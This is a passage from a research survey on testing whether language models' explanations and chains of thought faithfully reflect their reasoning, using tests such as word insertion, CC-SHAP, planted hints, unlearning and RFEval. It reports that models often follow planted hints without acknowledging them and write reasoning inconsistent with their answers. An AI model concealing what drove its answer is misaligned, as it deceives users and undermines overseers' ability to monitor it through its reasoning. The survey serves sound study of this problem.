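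For example, one CoS-E question is "Where can books be read?", with the choices "shelf", "table" and "backpack". The model answered "table". When the researchers changed the question to "Where outside can books be read?", the model switched to "backpack" and gave the explanation "books are usually stored in backpacks." Adding "outside" changed the answer, but the explanation did not mention it.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a second T5 model to propose insertions and tried four candidates at each of four random positions. They also tried random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Besides CoS-E, they used ComVE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to identify the sentence that violates common sense. In one pair, a woman eats an egg for breakfast every day in one sentence and a table in the other.

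They tested the four ways of generating explanations that Hase and colleagues had compared. The table combines the results from both methods of finding insertions and shows them as percentages of all test items.

| How the system explains | CoS-E: answer changed | CoS-E: changed, insertion not mentioned | ComVE: answer changed | ComVE: changed, insertion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation for every choice, then the answer | 63.6% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 51.9% |
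| One explanation, then the answer | 67.5% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 48.7% |
| The answer, then an explanation of it | 56.8% | 48.6% | 58.1% | 42.9% |
| An explanation written without reference to the answer | 59.9% | 51.1% | 61.1% | 48.2% |

When inserted text changed the answer to a question, the new explanation did not mention that text 82% to 88% of the time on CoS-E and 74% to 84% of the time on ComVE. Writing the explanation before the answer did not help, since a system that does this had the highest failure rate on CoS-E.

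These figures do not estimate how many of a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because the test examines explanations of edited questions and the failure rate depends on the number of attempts. The researchers made up to 32 attempts per item, and more would probably have found more failures. Some insertions also produce odd English, such as "What happens when increasingly spending money without paying someone back?"

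An explanation that leaves out the inserted word may still be faithful, since explanations are rarely complete and it may report another real influence on the answer. The insertion may also work indirectly, by making the model rely more on a different part of the question. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare, and they think an explanation should mention the insertion anyway, because adding it changed the answer. Training data may also explain some omissions, because the models learned from the short human explanations in CoS-E, which leave little room for an extra adverb.

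The automatic check looked only for the exact inserted words, so it could have wrongly flagged explanations that paraphrased them. One of the researchers therefore read 800 outputs and found no such paraphrases.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the reason in an explanation is enough to produce the same answer. For ComVE, they replaced the sentence the model had accepted as sensible with the model's explanation. If the explanation gives the model's real reason for rejecting the other sentence, the model should still reject that sentence.

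In one case, the model had to choose between "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks." It correctly rejected the sentence about monkeys and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." When the researchers replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation, the model rejected its own explanation and gave "Monkeys have long necks" as the reason.

The answer changed in 22.7% and 28.5% of cases for the two systems that use separate models to explain and to answer, and in 36.9% and 40.3% for the two that use a single model. The systems with separate models did better on this test but slightly worse on the insertion test, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

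A model guessing between the two sentences would change its answer half the time, so a 40% failure rate is poor. But some failures may result from the unfamiliar form of the rebuilt pairs. In the training data, the two sentences usually differ by a few words and neither is a general comment on the other.

Atanasova and colleagues could not run this test on CoS-E because its explanations don't follow a regular pattern that could be used to rebuild a question. They suggest training a model to rebuild the questions instead. For the question about the drunk man whom nobody could understand, the explanation was that drunk people have difficulty speaking. The new question would be "What do drunk people have difficulty with?", and "speaking" would replace "slurred speech" among the choices.

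Even with such a model, the test would assume that a good explanation is enough without the question. That is doubtful, because people write explanations for readers who have seen the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave T5 the human explanations and answer choices from version 1.11 of CoS-E, it reached 68.6% accuracy without the questions and 80.8% with them. An explanation could therefore fail the reconstruction test because it is incomplete, even if everything in it is faithful.

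### The correlational counterfactual test

A model can always pass the insertion test by copying the whole question into its explanation, because the copy will contain any inserted word. But the copy doesn't show which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out this loophole in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and argued that an explanation should mention influential words more often than words without influence.

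They also objected that the insertion test counts only changes in the model's top answer. An insertion that raises the probability of a choice from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not. They instead measured the total shift in the probabilities:

shift = ½ × sum over all choices of |probability after − probability before|

One question from ECQA asks where a business restaurant is likely to be. Llama 2 gave "business sector" a probability of 84.6% and "mall" 5.4%. Inserting "halal" before "business restaurant" changed these to 41.9% and 34.7%. The shift across all five choices was 0.43, but "business sector" was still the top answer, so the original test would not have counted the insertion.

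The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) calculates Pearson's correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Because a mention is a yes-or-no matter, the formula reduces to:

CCT = (average shift if mentioned − average shift if not) ÷ standard deviation of all shifts × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of explanations that mention the insertion. Suppose four insertions cause shifts of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, and the explanations mention only the first two. The average shift is 0.5 for the mentioned words and 0.075 for the others, the standard deviation of all four shifts is about 0.2246, and p is 0.5. The score is 0.425 ÷ 0.2246 × 0.5, or about 0.95. If the explanations had mentioned only the last two words, the score would have been −0.95. Explanations that copied the question would mention all four words and earn no credit, because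 the correlation is undefined when the mentions do not vary.

#### Results on ECQA and ComVE

Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2. Each prompt contained 20 examples from the dataset, with human explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and used another version of Llama 2 to discard the 80% of insertions that made the least sense. In the table, "omitted" is the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanation did not mention, which is the failure rate in the original insertion test.

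| Model and order | ECQA accuracy | ECQA omitted | ECQA CCT | ComVE omitted | ComVE CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, answer first | 54.1% | 30.4% | 0.047 | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| 7B, explanation first | 55.2% | 31.7% | 0.065 | 78.7% | 0.125 |
| 13B, answer first | 68.0% | 28.6% | 0.055 | 82.0% | 0.036 |
| 13B, explanation first | 71.4% | 30.2% | 0.036 | 78.4% | 0.201 |
| 70B, answer first | 79.7% | 24.1% | 0.083 | 70.0% | 0.172 |
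| 70B, explanation first | 77.8% | 28.8% | 0.038 | 69.2% | 0.238 |

The ECQA explanations mention most inserted words whether or not those words affect the prediction. Their correlations are therefore close to zero, although they look far more faithful than the ComVE explanations by the original test. For example, inserting "elaborate" into a question about where to find "elaborate fish for sale" barely changed the probabilities, but the explanation repeats the word for every choice, starting with "Elaborate fish for sale can be found at a market."

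Even the best ECQA score, 0.083, is very low. Its square is less than 0.01, so the mentions account for less than 1% of the variation in the shifts. The score is low partly because of the examples in the prompt. ECQA's annotators had to discuss every choice, and Llama 2 imitated their explanations by repeating much of the question each time. Siegel and colleagues warn that such examples can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model.

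The test also checks for words without checking whether the explanation makes sense. When the researchers changed a question to "What will you skilfully do after you are awake?", the explanation dismissed one choice with "Open eyes is not skilful." This counts as a mention, although it barely explains why the choice is wrong. The test does not detect synonyms either, so it may miss some real mentions.

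#### Model size and length of explanation

A follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), studied the tradeoff between concise and comprehensive explanations in 75 models from 13 families. It also introduced two more measures. One of them, phi-CCT, is a simpler version of the correlational test that does not need the model's probabilities, which makers of commercial models often withhold. Phi-CCT scores explain most of the variance in scores on the original test.

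The other measure, F-AUROC, reflects how well a model can explain itself at different levels of detail, and it does not depend on how many insertions are influential. The level of detail matters because a model that writes short explanations by default will leave out more words than a model that writes longer ones, even if both can identify the important words.

Larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful on every measure in the follow-up. The earlier ECQA results show this less clearly, since the 70B model scored highest when it answered first but lower than the 7B model when it explained first. A trend across 75 models is better evidence than six scores from one family, but being more faithful than smaller models doesn't mean that a given explanation from a large model is faithful.

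### Explanations that contradict each other

Another way to expose a bad explanation is to get the model to contradict it. Camburu and colleagues introduced this approach in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019). Jang, Majumder and colleagues developed it further in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) and applied it to CoS-E. In their example, a passenger asks a self-driving car why it stopped at a traffic light, and the car replies that the light is red. When the passenger rewords the question slightly, the car replies that the light is green. Either the car made its decision badly or one of its explanations is unfaithful.

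Jang and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model contradict an explanation it had already written. They first created contradictory statements by adding or removing "not", replacing an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replacing the last noun with an unrelated one. They took the opposites and unrelated nouns from ConceptNet. A second model then proposed changes to the input that might lead the first model to write one of these statements. For CoS-E, it could change only the two wrong choices, not the question or the right answer. The search succeeded if the first model's new explanation matched one of the contradictory statements.

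One question was what would kill you first on the surface of the sun. The choices were "heat", "light" and "life on earth", and CAGE answered "heat". When the search replaced "life on earth" with "darkness", CAGE gave the same answer but with an explanation that contradicted its earlier one.

The search found a contradiction for only 0.42% of the questions with CAGE and 0.95% with a small version of the T5 model that Narang and colleagues had trained. CoS-E version 1.0 has 950 questions outside its training set, so these rates correspond to about four and nine questions. Human raters had scored the T5 model's explanations higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.43 for CAGE on a scale from 0 to 1. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that better-rated explanations are not necessarily more consistent, but a difference of five questions is too small to show which model contradicts itself more.

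The low rates are not strong evidence of consistency. The search counts only contradictions that match a statement generated by its rules, so it would miss those worded differently. It also changes only the wrong choices, which the explanation may not mention. A contradiction does not prove unfaithfulness either, because changing the choices might change how the model reasons, and each explanation could faithfully report a different line of thought. At least one of the two explanations must still be false, so the search also finds errors of fact.

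To reduce contradictions, Jang and colleagues added facts from ConceptNet related to each question to the input. For the question about the sun, CAGE then generated two compatible explanations, that light and heat are forms of energy and, after the choices were changed, that the sun produces both. The rate of contradictions fell from 0.42% to 0.11% for CAGE, or by about three questions, and from 0.95% to 0.84% for the T5 model, or by about one question. Ratings of the explanations stayed about the same.

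### Self-consistency and CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another, rather than faithfulness. A model could use one process to choose an answer and another to explain it, and still produce outputs that agree. They compare the usual tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, hoping to find an inconsistency. If the officer finds none, the suspect may be honest, or the officer may not have asked the right question.

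They also criticise the individual tests. They consider Wiegreffe and colleagues' standards for passing too loose, and note that an inserted word can change an answer indirectly. But they agree that a faithful explanation has to be self-consistent, so in their view a failed test still counts against an explanation.

#### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that does not require editing the question. It compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

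To calculate a word's contribution, they hide different combinations of input words and record how the probability of the model's output changes when the word is present. The average of these changes, with suitable weights, is the word's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. With many words there are too many combinations to try, so they use a random sample. Then they divide each value by the total size of all the values, so that contributions to the answer and to the explanation are on the same scale:

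share of word j = value of word j ÷ sum of the absolute values of all words

An explanation has many output words, so the shares are calculated for each word and then averaged. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, which measures how closely they point in the same direction on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose three input words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer. If their shares for the explanation are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is about 0.98. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is only about 0.46, because the word that mattered most to the answer hardly affected the explanation.

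#### Commonsense results

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and the earlier tests to eleven open models, using 100 items from each of five tasks. Their commonsense task was ComVE. The table shows six of the models, which answered before explaining. The insertion and reconstruction columns give the share of items that passed.

| Model | Accuracy | Insertion | Reconstruction | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
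| Llama 2 7B chat | 62% | 86% | 19% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 94% | 61% | 47% | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 94% | 75% | 48% | 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 48% | 22% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Falcon 40B instruct | 91% | 22% | 46% | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 | 49% | 35% | 100% | 0.00 |

The tests give sharply different results for the same model. Llama 2 7B chat looks faithful on the insertion test and unfaithful on the reconstruction test, while Falcon 7B shows the opposite. With 100 items, the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points, far too small to explain these gaps.

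Some high scores are weak evidence of faithfulness. GPT-2, a much older model, passed the reconstruction test every time, although its accuracy was no better than guessing. A model that always picks the first sentence would get the same result, because its answer would never change. GPT-2 also had the highest CC-SHAP score of the eleven models on ComVE, at 0.35, when it explained before answering.

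For explanations written after the answer, all eleven CC-SHAP scores on ComVE lie between −0.09 and 0.12, so the words that influenced the answers had little relation to those that influenced the explanations. Across the five tasks, chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the versions without chat training. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with size among models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, whereas the later study of 75 models did find one. The two studies used different measures and ranges of models, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

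CC-SHAP scores hardly changed when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on ComVE with seven of the models. Scores on the earlier tests varied a good deal, because the models wrote a different explanation each time. Parcalabescu and Frank count CC-SHAP's stability as an advantage, but it may also be a weakness. If a model writes two different explanations and both get nearly the same score, the score can't depend much on their content.

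#### Replies to the objection

Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, though they think it comes closer to a model's inner workings than tests of output alone. They include Siegel and colleagues' correlational test in their criticism, even though it uses the model's probabilities. They suggest that future work analyse models' internal mechanisms directly.

Siegel and colleagues reply that their test does reveal something about how a model reasons. If inserting a word changes the model's probabilities, the model's decision depends on that word in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a reliable result. One earlier method used a model's internal activity to detect statements the model "knows" are untrue, but later work found that it often picked up features unrelated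 to knowledge.

This dispute is partly about what to call the tests. Both sides agree that editing the input can reveal inconsistencies and that no current test can establish that an explanation is faithful. Siegel and colleagues think a reliable assessment may need tests of both outputs and internal mechanisms. Sun (2026) also concludes, in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, that no single measure is enough for every task. The thesis is unrelated to the CoS-E audit by Sun and colleagues.

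The insertion test, the correlational test and CC-SHAP are also limited, especially for commonsense questions, because they track words in the input and not the background knowledge that a good explanation adds. In the basketball example, researchers can remove the hole from the question and see whether the answer changes. But the question never states the fact about air pressure, so editing the question will not show whether the model used that fact. If the model writes the fact down before it answers, researchers can alter the written fact and see whether the answer changes.

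## Tests of whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A chain of thought looks more trustworthy than an explanation added afterwards, because it comes before the answer and can influence it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make a model write its reasoning first. One is to prompt it with worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step". The other is to train it to do so automatically, which produces what they call a large reasoning model.

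This order also makes the text easier to test. Researchers can cut the reasoning short, insert an error into it, or replace it with meaningless text. They can also plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions its use.

But text can help a model reach an answer without explaining how it did so. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person may do several steps mentally and write down only the result, or may use private abbreviations. The person needs the words on the board to reach the solution, but an observer could still misread how they found it. A language model similarly writes one token at a time, and only the text so far carries information from one step to the next.

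A model could therefore write "the ball has a hole", use the fact about air pressure without stating it, and answer "full of air". The answer would depend on the text even though the text left out the reason for it. Researchers therefore need one test for whether the answer depends on the text and another for whether the text reveals what led to the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

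Rajani and colleagues had already shown that misleading explanations lowered BERT's accuracy, but BERT had not written those explanations itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model on its own reasoning. They used an assistant with 175 billion parameters, eight multiple-choice tasks and four tests that later studies have adopted:

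- Early answering: they cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point.
- Adding mistakes: a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the assistant continued its reasoning from there.
- Filler: they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- Paraphrasing: a second model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the assistant wrote the rest.

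The early answering and adding mistakes tests check whether the model had already settled on its answer. Lanham and colleagues score each test by roughly the average share of cases in which the answer changed, across all the points where they cut or altered the text. A score of 0 means the answer never changed. The table shows two tasks that involve common sense and two that do not. OpenBookQA combines elementary science with everyday knowledge, LogiQA comes from a civil service logic exam, and AQuA consists of algebra problems.

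| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |

On OpenBookQA, the full reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. The model could evidently answer most of the science questions without writing anything first. On HellaSwag, the reasoning influenced answers somewhat more, and accuracy fell by nearly five points when the model reasoned first. Accuracy on LogiQA hardly changed, although its answers depended on the reasoning more than those of any other task except AQuA, so the change in accuracy is a poor guide to how much the reasoning influences the answer.

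An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is hard to interpret. The assistant kept writing after the mistake and may have corrected it, which would mean that it was using the text. The mistake may also have concerned a detail that did not affect the answer. Some altered sentences may have contained no mistake, since Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of them contained a plausible one.

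The filler test replaces the written reasoning with rows of dots to check whether the model benefits just from having more computation before it answers. The dots did not raise accuracy on any task, and long rows lowered it slightly on OpenBookQA. The paraphrasing test rewords the reasoning to check whether the original wording carries hidden information that the model uses. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, which makes such hidden information unlikely in this model. Neither test rules out that the model leaves steps out of its written reasoning, because a paraphrase omits the same steps as the original.

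Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. They suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer without the reasoning, and so relies on it less. Siegel and colleagues later studied 75 models and found that larger ones were better at mentioning inserted words that affected their answers. These results are compatible, because a model can rely less on its written reasoning and still be better at naming what matters in a question.

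### How much chain of thought helps on commonsense questions

If models' answers to commonsense questions depend on their written reasoning, that reasoning should make the answers more accurate. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of models with and without chain of thought from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. For all other tasks together, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

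Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and written reasoning again helped little on commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, the score changes for nine of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.6. Averaging the published scores of all 14 models gives a gain of about 0.1 points on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects, and 2.3 on WinoGrande, which tests what a word in a sentence refers to. On StrategyQA, the average gain was 4.3 points, and 11 of the 14 models improved. StrategyQA questions require several facts, so writing down one fact before looking for the next may help.

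*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight newer open models of three types. Instruction-tuned models are trained on examples and human feedback to follow requests, and here they wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Reasoning models are trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and they write long reasoning by default. Distilled models learned to reason by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy without and then with written reasoning.

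| Model | Type | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | 82% → 80% | 63% → 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 87% → 86% | 69% → 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 74% → 74% | 70% → 72% |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning | 85% → 84% | 71% → 78% |
| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 84% → 87% | 73% → 81% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Distilled | 20% → 66% | 48% → 59% |
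| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Distilled | 19% → 86% | 47% → 78% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Distilled | 20% → 71% | 47% → 65% |

The first five models repeat the earlier pattern, with little or no gain on CommonsenseQA and usually a larger one on StrategyQA. The distilled models show much larger gains, but they start from about the scores that random guessing would give on five-choice and yes-or-no questions. They probably have the knowledge to do better, since the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 87% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly without reasoning. More likely, they learned always to reason first, so they answer almost arbitrarily when a prompt demands an immediate answer. If so, the 67-point gain for the larger distilled Qwen model overstates what the reasoning adds.

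#### What a small gain implies

A small gain in accuracy from written reasoning does not show that the model would have given the same answers without it. If the reasoning corrects five wrong answers out of 100 and makes five correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the reasoning changed ten answers.

Even if every answer stays the same, the text may still describe how the model reached them. A model that has to answer at once may silently connect a hole with escaping air. Given room to write, it may write down the same connection and use what it wrote to answer. The text would then be accurate but unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, though it can be unfaithful in more ways.

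*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that whether an answer changes without reasoning should be treated separately from whether the reasoning is faithful. Models that began with a strong belief about the answer mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial belief was weak. Counting unchanged answers would therefore flag the questions with the strongest initial beliefs, where the reasoning was less often unfaithful.

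### Following the answer's probability through the text

Accuracy and final answers show only the end result, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked what happens while the model reasons. They took the model's final answer and divided its reasoning into steps at the paragraph breaks. After each step, they asked the model to answer on the basis of the reasoning so far and recorded the probability it gave to that final answer:

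confidence after step i = P(final answer | question, steps 1 to i)

Suppose a model answers "full of air" to the basketball question. If its confidence in that answer is 95% before it writes any reasoning and stays there, the reasoning had little visible influence. If its confidence starts at 30% and jumps to 90% after the sentence about escaping air, that sentence probably influenced the answer.

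Across CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and seven sets of harder questions, the distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. When the reasoning models changed their answer, they corrected a mistake more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

The confidence curves show the same division. The instruction-tuned models' curves were mostly flat, except on difficult questions such as those in GPQA, a graduate-level science set. Qwen3's curves were also often flat, while QwQ's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. In the distilled models, confidence rose clearly during the reasoning, often with a sharp increase at the last step.

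Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their reasoning, whereas instruction-tuned models often use it to justify an answer they already have. For commonsense questions, the conclusion about instruction-tuned models is better supported, because a distilled model that starts from an arbitrary answer will nearly always change it, whatever its reasoning contains. With five choices, a random first answer would differ from the final one 80% of the time.

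The models' initial uncertainty is consistent with this. On a scale from 0 (certain of one choice) to 1 (all choices equally likely), the distilled models averaged 0.59 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.14 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.13 for the reasoning models. The distilled models therefore preferred some choices from the start, but those choices were correct no more often than guesses.

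Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the sharp rise in confidence at the last step as a sign that the model needed the whole chain to reach its answer. But Lanham and colleagues observed that their model almost always stated its answer in the final steps. If the distilled models do this too, their confidence would jump because the chain already states the answer. Removing sentences that name a choice, or checking confidence just before them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

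### Planted hints

A confidence curve shows whether the written reasoning influences the answer, but not whether the reasoning leaves out something important. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for such omissions, using prompts with examples biased towards a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues' summary, the model's answer followed the bias, but its reasoning gave a different justification and never mentioned the biased examples. The test resembles inserting a word into the question, except that the researchers know which answer the addition favours.

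Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two kinds of hint, each pointing to a randomly chosen option. One was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, D. The other was a block of computer-readable information about the question that marked one option as the answer. In their example, the question asks where in Spanish-speaking North America to get great coffee, and the block marks "mildred's coffee shop" as correct instead of "mexico".

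The analysis included only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. GPT-4.1 judged whether the written reasoning identified the hint as the reason for the choice. Merely mentioning the hint did not count. The CommonsenseQA scores below are the share of switches that met this standard, adjusted for switches expected by chance.

| Model | Type | Professor's opinion | Marked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
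| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Distilled | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Distilled | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Distilled | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The instruction-tuned models almost never acknowledged using a hint. The reasoning models did so much more often, but still failed to in more than half of the cases where they switched their answer to match the professor's opinion. The rate of acknowledgment also depends on the kind of hint. The smaller distilled Qwen model acknowledged the hint in about two-fifths of its switches in one condition and almost none in the other, so a single test of this kind cannot give a general rate for a model.

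The scores also do not show how often a model's explanations omit its reasons on ordinary questions, which contain no planted hint. They cover one type of omission, which researchers chose because they can check it. Explanations that mention the hints may still omit other influences, such as a loose association between words.

#### Influence without openness

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then combined the two methods by drawing confidence curves for the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. They expected flat curves where the reasoning omitted the hint, because if the hint alone had determined the answer, the model should have been confident before it wrote anything.

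The smaller distilled models did not fit this expectation. On CommonsenseQA, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence in the hinted answer rose as it reasoned, even when the text never acknowledged the hint. The reasoning helped lead the model to the hinted answer without showing where that answer came from. The model's confidence curves looked similar when it did acknowledge the hint.

Reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. When QwQ answered GPQA questions, its confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and stayed fairly steady, even when the model wrote that it was relying on the hint. In those cases, the written reasoning included an important cause of the answer but had little effect on the answer itself.

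This is a problem for any definition of faithfulness based only on whether the reasoning influences the answer. Cutting the reasoning short would make the distilled model look faithful, because its answer depends on the text, and QwQ look unfaithful. Yet a reader would learn more from QwQ's reasoning about why the model chose its answer. Neither model passes both tests in these cases, and running only one test would miss the failure that the other detects.

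### Erasing the knowledge behind a step

Deleting a fact from the written reasoning does not remove it from the model. If a model writes that a hole lets air escape and still answers "full of air" after researchers delete that sentence, it may have used the fact without stating it. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) address this by changing the model itself.

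Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that audited CoS-E, describe the method in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. The method first divides the reasoning into steps. For each step, further training adjusts the model's parameters to make it less likely to produce an informative word in that step, and the altered model then answers the question again. The reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer.

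Long chains have an advantage under this rule, because every additional step is another chance for the answer to change. Sun, Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of steps that matter:

score = steps whose unlearning changes the answer ÷ all steps

If one step out of four changes the answer, the original rule gives 1 and this score gives 0.25.

For commonsense questions, the method can test background knowledge that the question never states, which editing the question cannot do. However, it can test only knowledge that the model wrote down, so it misses unstated influences on the answer. The change to the model may also affect more than intended. Making a model less likely to write "air" in a sentence about punctures might also affect how it handles the choice "full of air", and its answer could change for that reason alone. Sun, Wang and colleagues report a stronger form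 of this problem in mathematics and programming, where the same numbers and symbols recur in unrelated questions.

### RFEval

The tests so far measure either influence or disclosure. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) measures influence and also checks whether the output is internally consistent. Each of its 7,186 items includes flawed reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote to support a particular wrong answer. The researchers let a model answer normally, then restart its reasoning with the flawed text already in place, as if the model had written it, and let it continue.

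An output counts as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Consistency: in both runs, the reasoning, any further explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion. If they do not, the text has to say openly what was wrong with the earlier part.
- Influence: the planted text changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

Han and colleagues used only cases in which the planted text supported a different conclusion from the model's own, because they would otherwise expect no change. They tested twelve open models and found that 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3 32B was the most faithful, at 73.3% of cases, and Magistral Small was the least faithful, at 26.1%.

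Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the researchers planted the flawed text. A model might continue the flawed argument and then give the answer that the argument opposes, without explaining the change. Detecting this is useful because the reasoning would mislead readers about where the answer came from.

The influence condition is more questionable. It treats a model that writes "that step is wrong", explains why and returns to its original answer as uninfluenced and therefore unfaithful, though many readers would call that good reasoning. Lack of influence caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, so changing this rule would probably lower the 49.7% but leave most of it.

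None of the seven tasks tests everyday knowledge, so the figure should not be applied to commonsense questions. Outputs were least often faithful in programming (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%). The other five tasks ranged from 51.7% for understanding biomedical texts to 70.2% for legal decisions. Han and colleagues think that a model must repair a planted error to finish a strict problem, and that it often does so without mentioning it, whereas legal questions allow several defensible arguments.

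Answers to commonsense questions may or may not depend on the written reasoning. Like legal questions, commonsense questions often allow more than one reasonable argument. But they are also easy for current models, and a model that already knows the answer may discard a planted error without mentioning it.

Training method made a more consistent difference than model size. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, Han and colleagues compared versions trained only on examples with versions that also had reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the share of faithful outputs fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. They attribute the drop to rewards that depend on correct answers and proper formatting, but not on whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer. Yet in tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the reasoning models, which were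 also trained with reinforcement learning, acknowledged hints most often. The same kind of training may make a model more likely to disclose what influenced its answer and less consistent in its reasoning.

The main results leave out closed commercial models, whose reasoning users often cannot edit. The models most people use are therefore the hardest to test this way.

### Training models to rely on their reasoning

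If a model's answers do not depend on its reasoning, researchers can try to train the model to use that reasoning. FRODO, by Paul and colleagues (2024), trains a model to prefer correct chains of reasoning over altered ones that lead to different answers. FRIT, by Swaroop and colleagues (2025), changes individual steps to see which ones affect the answer, then trains the model to prefer chains whose steps affect it. Sun, Wang and colleagues point out that each method improves one particular kind of faithfulness. An improvement on one test would mean little if results on the others stayed the same or got worse.

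They built a framework called FaithMATE to find out how often that happens. For each question, a model writes several chains of thought, and one faithfulness test scores them all. They then train the model to write chains like the highest-scoring one and, in one of two versions, also to avoid chains like the lowest-scoring one. Finally, they run the other faithfulness tests on the trained model.

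They applied this to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They used Lanham and colleagues' four tests, the unlearning test and CC-SHAP, which compares the words that influence the answer with those that influence the reasoning. For the four tests, they recorded how far the probability of the answer fell, which detects smaller effects than counting changed answers. They left out tests with planted hints because the results depend heavily on how researchers define admitting to a hint.

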